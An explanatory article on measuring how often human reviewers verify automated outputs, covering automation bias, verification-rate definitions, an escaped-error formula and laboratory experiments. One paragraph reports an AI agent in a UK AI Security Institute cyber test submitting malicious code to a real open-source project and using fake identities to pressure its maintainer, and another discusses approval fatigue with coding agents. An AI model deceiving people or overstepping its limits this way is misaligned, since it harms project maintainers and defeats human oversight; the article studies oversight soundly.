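# Measuring whether human reviewers check automated outputs before relying on them

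## Human review of automated outputs and the check it depends on

In human review of automated outputs, a computer system processes cases and a person decides or confirms what happens to some of them. Hospitals, welfare offices, employers and software teams all use it. The system may analyze a scan, score an application or write code, and the person then accepts, changes or rejects the result. People who design such arrangements often call the reviewer a "human in the loop", and they cite the reviewer when asked why a system that sometimes errs is safe to use.

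The value of human review depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer may compare the output with the record, image or document it is based on, or may only read the output and approve it because it seems plausible. Both leave the same approval, so the approval alone doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the output against anything.

### One case in a review queue

Suppose a benefits office pays housing support to people on low incomes and uses software to screen 1,500 claims a day. For each claim, the software compares the claimant's declared income with payroll records from employers and turns any mismatch into a score from 0 to 100. If the score is above 70, it raises a flag, an automated output that marks a case as needing action or attention. On an ordinary day it flags 90 claims. The other 1,410 are unflagged cases, meaning the software processed them without raising a flag, and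 the office pays them without anyone reading them.

One of the 90 has a score of 82. The reviewer's screen shows the score, a line reading "declared income below payroll income", and three buttons for suspending the payment, dismissing the flag or referring the claim to a colleague. The claimant's payslips are scanned pages in a separate document store with its own login. They are the source material, the record she could use to test the flag independently. The flag is wrong because the employer paid a single sum of back pay in March and the software treated it as a regular wage. One line of the March payslip explains the whole mismatch, but the reviewer's screen doesn't show it.

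Checking a flag against the payslips takes the reviewer about six minutes, because she has to log in, search for the claimant, open three scans and compare the figures. She has 90 flags to review in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves five minutes for each. Even if she did nothing but check payslips, she would get through only 75. So however conscientious she is, she will decide some flags from the summary alone. The office made this unavoidable when it set her workload, perhaps without realizing it.

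On the same day, a second claimant has a job he did not declare. His employer misspelled his surname, the software found no matching payroll record, and the claim scored 4. No reviewer sees the claim. A person who searched the payroll file by address would find the employer's entry, but no one is assigned to do that.

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a similar imagined queue for students' support enquiries. Software sorts each message, recommends a priority and drafts a reply. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer. Staff are free to disagree with the software, but they have little information on which to base a disagreement, because the summary may omit something important. With dozens of cases waiting, approval is also the quickest option.

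*Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, recorded participants' time and clicks in applicants' data, which they could work through level by level. In the first task, the 28 people in the control group spent an average of 234 seconds on the second level, 48 seconds in its detail pages and 27 seconds on the third level. Their clicks fell from about 28 to 12 to fewer than 2. Time on the third level varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. These figures don't separate the effort of going deeper from the amount there was to read at each level, so they are only a rough guide to how much effort a check takes. Still, if decisive information is three levels down, many people probably won't reach it.

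### Presence, approval, checking and catching

An organisation that reports "a person reviews every flag" may mean any of four things. It could mean that a person is present with the authority and tools to intervene, or that a person approves, so no action follows until someone presses a button. It could also mean that a person checks, which here always means opening and examining the source material before deciding on the case, or that a person catches errors by recognising and correcting wrong outputs.

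A reviewer's presence is the easiest part of human review to arrange and to prove. But as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Nor does the reviewer's approval. A reviewer who checks looks at evidence that the system did not select for her, but she may still miss the error, for example by opening the payslip and overlooking the back pay. Catching an error does not prove that she checked, either. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers handling the same wrong flag from the benefits office.

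| What the reviewer does | Decision | Check? | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary and agrees | Suspends payment | No | No |
| Opens the payslips, overlooks the back pay | Suspends payment | Yes | No |
| Opens the payslips, sees the back pay | Dismisses the flag | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers that this employer pays arrears every March | Dismisses the flag | No | Yes |

The two reviewers who suspended the payment let through an escaped error, which is a wrong output that passes human review uncorrected. The number of escaped errors in a queue depends mainly on how often the system is wrong, how often reviewers check and how often a check succeeds. Reviewers also occasionally catch an error from memory or instinct without checking. Managers who find escaped errors will want to know what failed, because the remedies differ. A reviewer who never opened the payslips may need more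 time or easier access to them. One who opened them and missed the line may need training or a clearer document.

### Automation bias and complacency

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied it in the 1990s. In a study of pilots flying with computerised cockpit displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The pilot could work out the state of the aircraft from the instruments but relies on the automated cue instead.

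Two kinds of error follow. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as when the reviewer suspends payment to the claimant with back pay. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no flag, as with the undeclared job. The cockpit definition assumes an operator who is watching and could have noticed the problem without a flag. In the benefits office, nobody watches the unflagged claims, so the office that designed the queue is more responsible for the omission than any reviewer.

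The definition of automation bias varies slightly between publications, and the difference matters to an auditor. In the abstract of the pilot study, the term refers to the errors themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes in full a longer definition from Mosier and co-workers, in which the term refers to the tendency that results in the errors. If a reviewer never opens a payslip during a week in which every flag happens to be right, she has shown no bias under the first definition, because she made no mistake, but has shown it all week under the second. An audit has to use the second, because the first would credit the reviewer for the software's accuracy. Automation bias here therefore means using an automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information, whether or not harm results.

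"Search" and "weighing" can also fail separately. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias more broadly, as over-reliance on an automated system, and includes people who favour the system's output despite contradictory information. This covers a reviewer who opens the payslip, sees a figure that does not fit the score, and accepts the score anyway. Counting checks will not reveal her over-reliance, because she did check, so an audit also needs to measure what reviewers recognise once they have looked.

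Complacency is an older idea about monitoring. An operator who supervises a machine that nearly always works gradually stops watching it closely and then misses a failure. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The evidence on workload is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found both omission and commission errors, but interruptions and more complex tasks did not make them more common.

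In a 2010 review, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. In complacency, operators pay less attention to the automated process because other tasks compete for it. In automation bias, they rely on a decision aid's output instead of attending to the other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that both occur among experts as well as novices, and that practice or instructions do not simply remove them. They also described a loop in which skipping a check becomes a little easier each time a person does it and nothing goes wrong. With a reliable system, this continues for a long time before anything goes wrong.

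The loop implies that as the software improves and wrong flags become rarer, reviewers will have fewer reasons to check, so the remaining errors may get less scrutiny than the worse system's errors did. Whether this happens in a particular workplace needs to be measured there.

### Compliance and reliance

Flagged and unflagged cases call for different responses from a reviewer, which Joachim Meyer named separately in 2004. Compliance is acting on a flag, and reliance is staying passive when there is none. In everyday speech, "relying on" a system covers both, which causes some confusion. Meyer reasoned that a sensible operator's compliance should depend only on how often flags are right (the positive predictive value), and reliance only on how often the absence of a flag is right (the negative predictive value).

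Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested whether people behave this way. Sixty students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether each grid contained a 3, which half of them did. In some blocks, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared before each grid. For two groups, red cues were right 90 per cent of the time, while green cues were right 75 per cent of the time in one group and 95 per cent in the other. For the other two groups, green cues were right 90 per cent of the time, while red cues were right 75 per cent of the time in one group and 95 per cent in the other. The experimenters also ran blocks without cues to measure how readily each participant reported a threat unaided, and measured compliance and reliance as departures from that baseline.

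As Meyer had predicted for compliance, the quality of the green cues made no significant difference to how people treated the red ones. Reliance did not follow the prediction, because false alarms from the red cues also reduced people's trust in the green ones. When red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time, participants showed no reliance on green cues, although green was right 90 per cent of the time. When red was right 95 per cent of the time, they did rely on green.

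Earlier researchers had suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. But every participant in this study learned after each trial whether the cue had been right, so the simple version of that explanation does not work. Wiczorek and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm. The participants also trusted the cues too little overall. In the groups with a 95 per cent cue, someone who only repeated the cue would have scored 3.03 on the standard index of how well a person tells targets from non-targets, but the participants averaged 2.39 in their last block with cues. Ignoring a good system also lowers performance, and an audit that rewarded reviewers for disagreeing would not detect this.

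This experiment was small, with 15 students per group, and it showed every participant the image on every trial, so nobody had to choose whether to open the source material. It gives a reason to measure behaviour on flagged and unflagged cases separately, since one does not predict the other, but it does not measure how often people check. Compliance does not measure this either, because a reviewer who suspends a flagged payment complies with the flag whether or not they read the payslips first.

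### Where the check is the safeguard

In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts dramatically reduced prescribing errors, so the software was worth having. The study concluded that clinicians need to verify alerts to tell whether they are correct, and that attempts to encourage verification had until then achieved little. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, which would mean that clinicians check least in the cases where the machine could have missed an illness.

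Software development has more recently acquired the same structure through AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent typically pauses before certain actions to request its user's permission. The request is the flag, and the command, file or changed code is the source material. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division AWS, makes human approval the safeguard for high-risk operations. It also warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and advises pausing only where human judgement would change the outcome. That is sensible, but it leaves every other action unflagged, so the protection depends on how actions are sorted into high and low risk as well as on the reviewer.

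Mitchell and colleagues report that users who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. As a shortcut, experienced developers treat the agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Neither shortcut is a check in the sense used here, because the plan is another output of the agent, and a test covers only what its writer thought of. The position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own reports. It makes a good case that people sometimes approve requests without reading them, but doesn't establish how common this is.

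In July 2026, an agent in a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the margin was narrow in several cases and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal isn't enough to calculate how often maintainers read contributions before accepting them. That would require counting the other contributions they accepted, both read and unread.

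The same count is missing wherever a law, a contract or a safety case names human review as the protection. The verification rate is the share of cases in which a reviewer checks the source material before deciding. A queue has at least two such rates, one for cases the system flags and one for cases it doesn't. In the hypothetical benefits office, the rate for the 1,410 unflagged claims is zero. The rate for flagged claims could be anything from zero to 75 in 90, and the approvals alone would not show where in that range it falls.

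## Defining the verification rate

An auditor has to decide what counts as a check before working out where the benefits office falls between zero and 75 checks in 90 flags. For example, the reviewer might open the claimant's February payslip, see an ordinary wage and suspend the payment, although the mismatch arose in March. A loose definition would count this as a check because she opened source material before deciding, but a stricter one would not, because nothing she opened could have shown her the back pay. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore count correctly and still report very different rates for the same office.

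### Four definitions of a check

The loosest definition counts a case as checked if the reviewer opened any source material before deciding. Most document systems can record this, and it gives a useful upper limit on the verification rate, since a reviewer who opened nothing can't have checked. But it counts opening the February payslip as a check, and if managers reward a high rate, reviewers can raise it with one click per case.

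A stricter definition requires the reviewer to open every item needed to settle the case. Opening only the February payslip would no longer count as verification, but opening the right page and taking nothing in still could. In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every item that would have shown the error.

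An auditor could therefore also require that the reviewer examined the items long enough to understand them. But time is a weak sign of understanding, because an experienced reviewer may read a payslip in five seconds and a distracted one may leave it open for five minutes. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also questioned participants. They stopped a simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected an automated diagnosis, then asked what the diagnosis had been, which readings the participant had opened and how the critical readings compared. Participants who had opened everything but could not report it had looked at the readings without taking them in. Others could report the contradictory readings correctly and still follow the wrong diagnosis, which the researchers called discounting. Even a test of understanding would count these participants as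 having checked properly, because they understood the evidence but misjudged it.

The strictest definition counts a check only if the reviewer finds an error in the output. This is closest to what people want from human review, but it can't be applied to correct outputs, which are nearly all of them in a good system. It also measures success rather than checking. A reviewer who catches an error by remembering that an employer pays arrears every March is counted as having checked without opening any document, while one who studies an illegible scan and misses the error is not.

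In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) excluded some of the lucky successes. Their participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, with advice from software that sometimes used inaccurate information but still recommended the right vehicle. Participants also judged whether the information was accurate. Accepting good advice counted as a hit only if both the choice and the judgment were correct.

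Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that some researchers infer complacency only when an operator has missed an error, even though complacency is supposed to explain the missed error. An auditor who infers from a missed error that nobody checked the output makes the same mistake.

For most audits, the best definition of a check is that the reviewer opened every needed item before deciding. An auditor can apply this definition to every case, whether or not the output was right, and can measure understanding and judgement separately through the detection rate, d. Reporting the looser any-source figure beside it is useful because a large gap between the two would mean that reviewers open files but often miss ones they need.

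### Which items a case needs

Someone has to write the list of needed items before looking at what reviewers did, or the list will tend to match whatever reviewers usually open. The standard method is a task analysis, a step-by-step study of what a person has to find out, and from where, to do a job correctly.

Manzey's group in Berlin did this for a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When part of the system failed, an alarm came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. Participants could test the diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each stayed hidden until they clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the log recorded exactly what they had on view. Because each fault had its own symptoms, the researchers could work out which readings would confirm a diagnosis unambiguously. Confirming the simplest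 faults took two readings, and others took three or four. The most complex took two readings and two interventions in the system, because readings alone could not distinguish between two possible diagnoses.

From this analysis, Manzey and colleagues calculated three measures:

- AVIS-N is the share of the necessary parameters that the participant opened. (AVIS stands for "automation verification information sampling".) Where a diagnosis also required interventions, these counted as necessary steps.
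- AVIS-R is the share of the relevant parameters that the participant opened. Relevant parameters include the necessary ones and others that are useful for a cross-check but not essential.
- Automation verification time is the number of seconds from the alarm to the first repair order, whether or not that order was correct.

AVIS-N and AVIS-R include only what the participant opened between the alarm and the first repair order. Participants had other reasons to look at the system, and someone whose first repair failed would look again, but neither kind of looking could have informed the first decision. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a version of the aid that carried out the repair itself, and there the period ended when the participant confirmed or vetoed the diagnosis. In the benefits office, the period would start when the flag appears and end when the reviewer first presses a button.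 If the reviewer suspends a payment at ten o'clock and opens the payslips at noon to answer a complaint, that flag counts as unchecked.

To write a list for the office, an analyst would ask what could make a flag of this type wrong. Payroll income can exceed declared income because of a single extra payment, because the payroll entry belongs to someone else, or because the employer later corrected the entry. Suppose the necessary items are the payslips for the month of the mismatch and the months on either side, while the employment contract and last year's claim are relevant but not necessary. A reviewer who opens everything except the March payslip, the only page that mentions back pay, has an AVIS-R of 80 per cent (four items of five) and an AVIS-N of 67 per cent (two of three).

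An average AVIS-N can therefore differ from the verification rate. For example, two reviewers, Anna and Ben, might each handle nine flags with three necessary payslips per flag. Anna opens two of the three payslips every time. Ben opens all three for six flags and none for the other three. Both open 18 of 27 payslips, so both have an average AVIS-N of 67 per cent. But Ben's verification rate is 67 per cent and Anna's is zero.

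A fixed list can also be unfair to an efficient reviewer. If she opens the March payslip first, sees the back pay and dismisses the flag, she has settled the case with one of the three items and has no reason to open the others. A reviewer needs to check every item to confirm a flag, because any of them might contradict it, but one clear contradiction is enough to reject it. The task analysis should list the findings that settle a case by themselves, and the auditor should count the check as complete once the reviewer finds one.

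### Separate rates for flags and unflagged cases

A verification rate also needs a denominator, the group of cases it describes. An audit should use at least three groups: flags the reviewer acted on, flags she dismissed, and unflagged cases. If she refers a flag to a colleague, the audit assigns it to a group once the colleague decides. The table gives hypothetical figures for one day in the benefits office.

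| Group | Cases | Checked before the decision | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags acted on (payment suspended) | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Flags dismissed (payment continues) | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Unflagged cases (payment continues) | 1,410 | 0 | 0% |

A missing check can do different harm in each group. An unchecked suspension may take money from someone entitled to it, and an unchecked dismissal may discard a correct warning. For an unflagged case, the danger is an omission error, and the list of needed items is usually longer because no alert indicates what to look for. There is also no alert to mark the start of the review period, so the auditor has to measure it from when the software finishes with the claim to when the office pays it.

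The rate for dismissed flags may be 90 per cent only because checks often lead to dismissals. Suppose the reviewer picked 32 of the 90 flags at random, opened the payslips, and dismissed the 18 flags that the payslips contradicted. Most dismissals would then follow a check even though she took no special care over dismissing flags. The rate for all 90 flags, 36 per cent, better describes how she works. The 20 per cent rate for suspensions measures how many of the claimants who lost their payments had someone look at their payslips first.

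Dividing the 32 checks by all 1,500 claims gives about 2 per cent, which mostly reflects how many claims the software left unflagged. Any overall figure needs deliberately chosen weights and should appear beside the separate rates.

### From verification rate to escaped errors

The verification rate matters because errors get through when reviewers don't check. Estimating these errors requires a group of outputs set by the system before any review, such as all flags or all unflagged cases. Flags that reviewers acted on are unsuitable, because reviewers have already removed the wrong flags they caught. The output error rate, e, is one minus the positive predictive value for flags and one minus the negative predictive value for unflagged cases.

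A wrong output can escape in two ways. The reviewer may check it and fail to recognise the error, which has probability v(1 − d). Or she may not check it and fail to reject it unaided, which has probability (1 − v)(1 − u), where u is the unaided catch rate. Adding these and multiplying by e gives:

escaped-error rate = e[v(1 − d) + (1 − v)(1 − u)] = e[1 − vd − (1 − v)u]

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 2 per cent are wrong. Reviewers recognise 80 per cent of wrong outputs when they check, and reject 5 per cent when they don't.

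| | v = 0.3 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Checked and caught | 48 | 144 |
| Checked but missed | 12 | 36 |
| Unchecked but caught | 7 | 1 |
| Unchecked and missed | 133 | 19 |
| Escaped errors | 145 | 55 |

In this example, tripling the verification rate prevents 90 errors from escaping. Each additional percentage point of checking prevents 1.5, because the reduction in escaped errors is e(d − u) multiplied by the change in v. Even if reviewers checked everything, 40 errors would escape, and the office could reduce those only by improving the software or the reviewers' ability to recognise errors.

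v and d must use the same definition of a check. Suppose reviewers open at least one item in 60 per cent of cases and every item needed in 30 per cent, and a test finds that they catch 80 per cent of errors when they have opened every item needed. Using 60 per cent for v and 80 per cent for d would assume that partial checks catch as many errors as full ones, and so overstate the share of errors the office catches. This mistake is easy to make when one team supplies the access records and another runs the test.

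The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to check right and wrong outputs, which is often false. They may be more likely to open the payslips when a flag looks odd, and wrong flags may look odd more often. But errors may also be most common in claims with long, confusing records, which are the most tedious to check. Strictly, v should be the verification rate among wrong outputs, and the overall rate is a poor guide to that when errors are rare. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, reviewers could check all or none of the wrong ones and still have an overall rate of 30 per cent. With d and u as before, between 40 and 190 errors could then escape. An auditor who has only the overall rate should report the estimate of 145 with that range. Planted errors can narrow the range, because they show how often reviewers check outputs that the auditor knows are wrong.

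The calculation excludes correct outputs that reviewers reject. Gegoff and colleagues call this disuse of automated advice, and an office that tries to reduce escaped errors should count it too.

### How much checking is enough

Although more checking always lowers escaped errors when d is higher than u, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki gave a reason in 2000 to be careful about setting the target at 100 per cent. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they objected that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so she will miss something even with the best possible schedule. A missed signal therefore doesn't prove that she looked too rarely. To show that, an investigator has to work out how often she should have looked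 (the optimal sampling rate) and compare her behaviour with it. The Berlin task analysis applied the same idea to the content of a check by fixing what a participant should have opened before measuring what they did open.

How often people check also depends on how much effort checking takes. Gegoff and colleagues describe models of attention in which people process information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. Some theorists conclude that checking a historically reliable system less often is adaptive, or sensible given experience, but this habit can also lead people to accept the system's rare mistakes. A low verification rate is therefore not enough to tell whether reviewers are being reasonable or careless.

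A simple rule gives a starting point. Checking a case lowers the probability of an escaped error from e(1 − u) to e(1 − d). If u is close to zero, the saving is about e × d, and checking is worthwhile when:

e × d × loss > cost of checking

The loss is the harm done by one escaped error, in the same units as the cost. Suppose a check costs 2 euros, an escaped error costs 500 euros and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of errors when they check. The threshold is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or an error rate of 0.5 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a 2-euro check prevents an expected loss of 8 euros. At 0.1 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 40 cents, and the office would do better to spend the reviewer's time elsewhere.

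If every case in a group has the same error rate, loss and checking cost, then under the rule the office should check all of them or none. A target in between makes sense when cases differ. If 30 of the 90 flags come from a type that is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other 60 from a type that is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time, the target is to check the 30 flags of the first type, or 33 per cent of the total. The office should still check a small random sample of the other 60. Otherwise it could not tell if their error rate rose from 0.2 to 3 per cent after a software update.

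Checking an output also keeps the reviewer from other work, and she gives up the most when other tasks compete for her attention. Models that include competing tasks can give different answers from the simple rule. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best sampling strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule a lower error rate always weakens the case for checking. An auditor who compares reviewers with an optimal rate should therefore publish the assumptions behind that rate.

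The more serious dispute is over whether costs should decide the matter at all. A claimant whose payment has stopped, or her lawyer, could object that she was entitled to have someone look at her evidence, and that the software's accuracy in other people's cases is irrelevant to that. Suppose the office suspends 10,000 payments on flags with an error rate of 0.4 per cent, just below the threshold. Forty suspensions are wrong, and checks would catch 32 of them, sparing those claimants 500 euros each, or 16,000 euros in total. But checking all 10,000 would cost the office 20,000 euros, so under the rule it checks none of them, and the 32 claimants bear the loss.

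A defender of the rule could answer that 500 euros is too low if a suspension can lead to eviction, and that at a loss of 50,000 euros the threshold falls to 0.005 per cent. That would justify checking almost everything, but the claimant's protection would still depend on an amount that someone else sets. A better argument for the rule is that reviewers have limited time, and other claimants wait while they confirm correct flags.

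For decisions against an individual, the claimant's objection seems stronger. An office could require a check before every suspension and use the cost rule for dismissals and unflagged claims. On the hypothetical day in the table, the reviewer would then have to check the 56 suspensions that went through unchecked as well as the 32 flags she did check, a total of 88 when she has time for 75.

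## What experiments that recorded every check have found

The reviewer in the hypothetical benefits office has time for 75 checks a day but may make fewer. Laboratory researchers can count checks directly when the source material stays hidden until someone clicks on it, as in the spacecraft simulation. Most of the experiments below come from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, and nearly all the participants were students.

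### Flags that are usually wrong and flags that are usually right

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the answer. At the same time, they inspected containers of finished product, which arrived at a rate of about six a minute and stayed for five seconds each. A red light meant that the plant's quality system had flagged the container as faulty, and a green light meant that it had not. Participants could click to send a container for rework, or do nothing and let it pass.

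The 200 participants in three of the experiments could also check a container. They clicked a button, picked the container from a list, waited two seconds and saw an image of its heat distribution, which always showed whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't fill orders. Participants were paid more if they scored more points. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and 2 for each right decision about a container, and lost 2 for each wrong decision.

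The quality system flagged 80 per cent of faulty containers and 40 per cent of sound ones for every participant. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5 per cent in one group to 81 per cent in another, which raised the positive predictive value (PPV) from 0.1 to 0.9. With 5 faulty containers in 100, the system flags 4 of them and 38 of the 95 sound ones, so about one flag in ten is right. With 81 faulty containers, it flags about 65 of them and 8 sound ones, so about nine flags in ten are right. The negative predictive value (NPV) fell from 0.98 to 0.41, because the system missed more faulty containers when more were present. Two offices that buy the same software can therefore get flags of very different reliability.

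Participants knew how accurate their flags were because they had practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and had then seen the true counts of right and wrong outputs.

When there was no way to check, many people ignored flags that were often wrong, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In the group where only one flag in ten was correct (a PPV of 0.1), participants acted on only about 16 per cent of flags by the second half of the session. Of the 35 people whose flags were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine flags in ten.

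It almost disappeared when 80 other participants had the check button. At every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, checking was the most common response to a flag. Of the 32 people with the two lowest PPVs, only two ignored more than half their flags in the second half of the session. At a PPV of 0.9, the most common response was to act on the flag without checking, but only 5 of 16 people did so almost every time. The other 11 acted without checking on 23 to 82 per cent of flags and checked most of the rest.

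Participants made more accurate decisions about flagged containers when the flags were least reliable. They were right about 98 per cent of flagged containers at a PPV of 0.1 and 95 per cent at 0.3, but only 82 per cent at 0.7 and 87 per cent at 0.9. Sending every flagged container for rework without checking would have scored about 90 per cent in the 0.9 group. Part of the shortfall may come from containers that passed because the participant did nothing for five seconds. But the main reason for the pattern is that participants checked unreliable flags and trusted reliable ones, so more of the system's remaining errors got through.

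The points can't explain this difference. Someone who ignores every flag at a PPV of 0.1 is wrong one time in ten, as is someone who acts on every flag at a PPV of 0.9. In both cases a check takes eight seconds and gains 0.4 points on average, because it has a one-in-ten chance of turning a loss of 2 points into a gain of 2. Yet participants checked almost all flags in the first case and far fewer in the second. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people feared missing a faulty container more than reworking a sound one. They also suggest that a mistake made by following a system may feel more excusable than one made by ignoring it. If the second explanation is right, it is bad for claimants in the benefits office, because the more excusable mistake there is wrongly suspending a payment.

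Participants checked unflagged containers less often, but they were sensitive to small changes in how often the green lights were right. They checked practically none of the green lights when 98 per cent were right, about 40 per cent when 93 per cent were right, and generally more as the NPV fell further. Both PPV and NPV differed between groups, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The participants had also been told how many faulty containers the system missed, which reviewers seldom know.

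Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, asked whether the stakes also affect how often people check. Their 72 students did a version of the digit-search task described earlier, with an automated cue and one second to look at each grid. Before deciding, they could give up 2 points for another three seconds with the grid. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Some students read that they were screening for cancer, and the others that they were sorting two kinds of tissue. The payoffs were identical, but the cancer description led students to take more second looks, mainly when their system was prone to false alarms. Everyone had already seen the grid once, so a second look is a weaker form of checking than opening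 a hidden file.

### Longer checks and busier reviewers

Manzey and colleagues then made checking slower in the chemical plant. Sixty new participants had to open both a temperature and a pressure reading to check a container, which took about 14 seconds instead of 8. They checked somewhat less often, and the drop was larger for unflagged containers than for flagged ones, but the overall pattern hardly changed. Checking remained the most common response to flags up to a PPV of 0.7, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80 per cent of their flags.

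Adding a second task made more difference. For the last 60 participants, a check again took eight seconds, but they also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order, which took at least 40 seconds per cycle. The table compares their most common response to a flag with that of participants with the same check but no coolant to replace.

| PPV | NPV | Commonest response with one other task | Commonest response with two other tasks |
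|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | Check | Ignore the flag |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | Check | Act without checking |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | Act without checking | Act without checking |

The cry-wolf effect appeared again, and three of the 12 people whose flags were correct only 10 per cent of the time (a PPV of 0.1) ignored more than 90 per cent of them. Busy participants also checked fewer of the unflagged containers, which showed a green light. When 93 per cent of green lights were correct (an NPV of 0.93), busy participants checked about 9 per cent of them, compared with about 40 per cent for participants with one other task. Even when more than a quarter of green lights were wrong, busy participants checked only about 30 per cent of them.

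These comparisons are between small groups of different people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the difference is plausible, though, so the verification rate an auditor measures in a quiet week may not hold in a week when half the team is on leave.

The length of a check could still matter, because the slower check took only six extra seconds, whereas the benefits reviewer needs six minutes to log in, find the scans and compare the figures. In the chemical plant, checking also reduced the amount of other work participants did. In the three groups with the poorest flags, they filled about 75 orders per session block when they couldn't check and about 61 when they could, roughly a fifth fewer.

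Designers sometimes try to save reviewers' time with graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is instead of only whether there is one. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey tested these alarms on people who could also check the source. Graded alarms brought no benefit over simple ones when the researchers raised the cost of checking.

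When a check has several steps, people may skip the laborious ones. In the spacecraft simulation, Manzey and colleagues found that participants completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1 per cent for those of medium complexity and 91.1 per cent for the most complex, which required interventions as well as readings. The drop was largest among participants whose automated aid carried out repairs for them. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. Similarly, a benefits reviewer might open the payslips but never phone the employer.

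### Opening everything and missing the error

The chemical plant experiments measure how often people check, but they provide little information about the detection rate, because anyone who opened the heat image could see whether the automated output was right. The spacecraft simulation provides more, because participants had to compare several readings and work out what they implied, so they could check a diagnosis properly and still miss that it was wrong.

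In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand. The next day, 14 worked without help throughout, and the other 42 used one of three versions of an automated aid for part of the session. One version gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the participant confirmed. The researchers told all 42 that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before starting a repair. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were right, and the 19th was wrong.

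Before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, these students had seemed to be very careful reviewers. They opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and the figure stayed steady for two hours. They did skip readings that were useful but not essential, which was arguably just efficient. Between 36 and 50 per cent of each group, 18 people in all, then accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard.

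The aid was still worth having, because participants who used it got almost all the other 18 faults right, compared with about 91 per cent for those working alone. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses per person with the aid and 17.3 without. But a manager who looked only at the average would not notice that people did much worse with the aid on the one fault where it was wrong.

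Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to check it. If all 24 people who caught the error had also checked fully, the detection rate among full checkers was 24 out of 35, or 69 per cent. That is the highest the rate could be, and it was lower if some of the 24 caught the error after a partial check.

Manzey and colleagues then compared how long people spent on each reading. While the aid was right, people who later missed its error spent about as long per reading as those who later caught it. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace.

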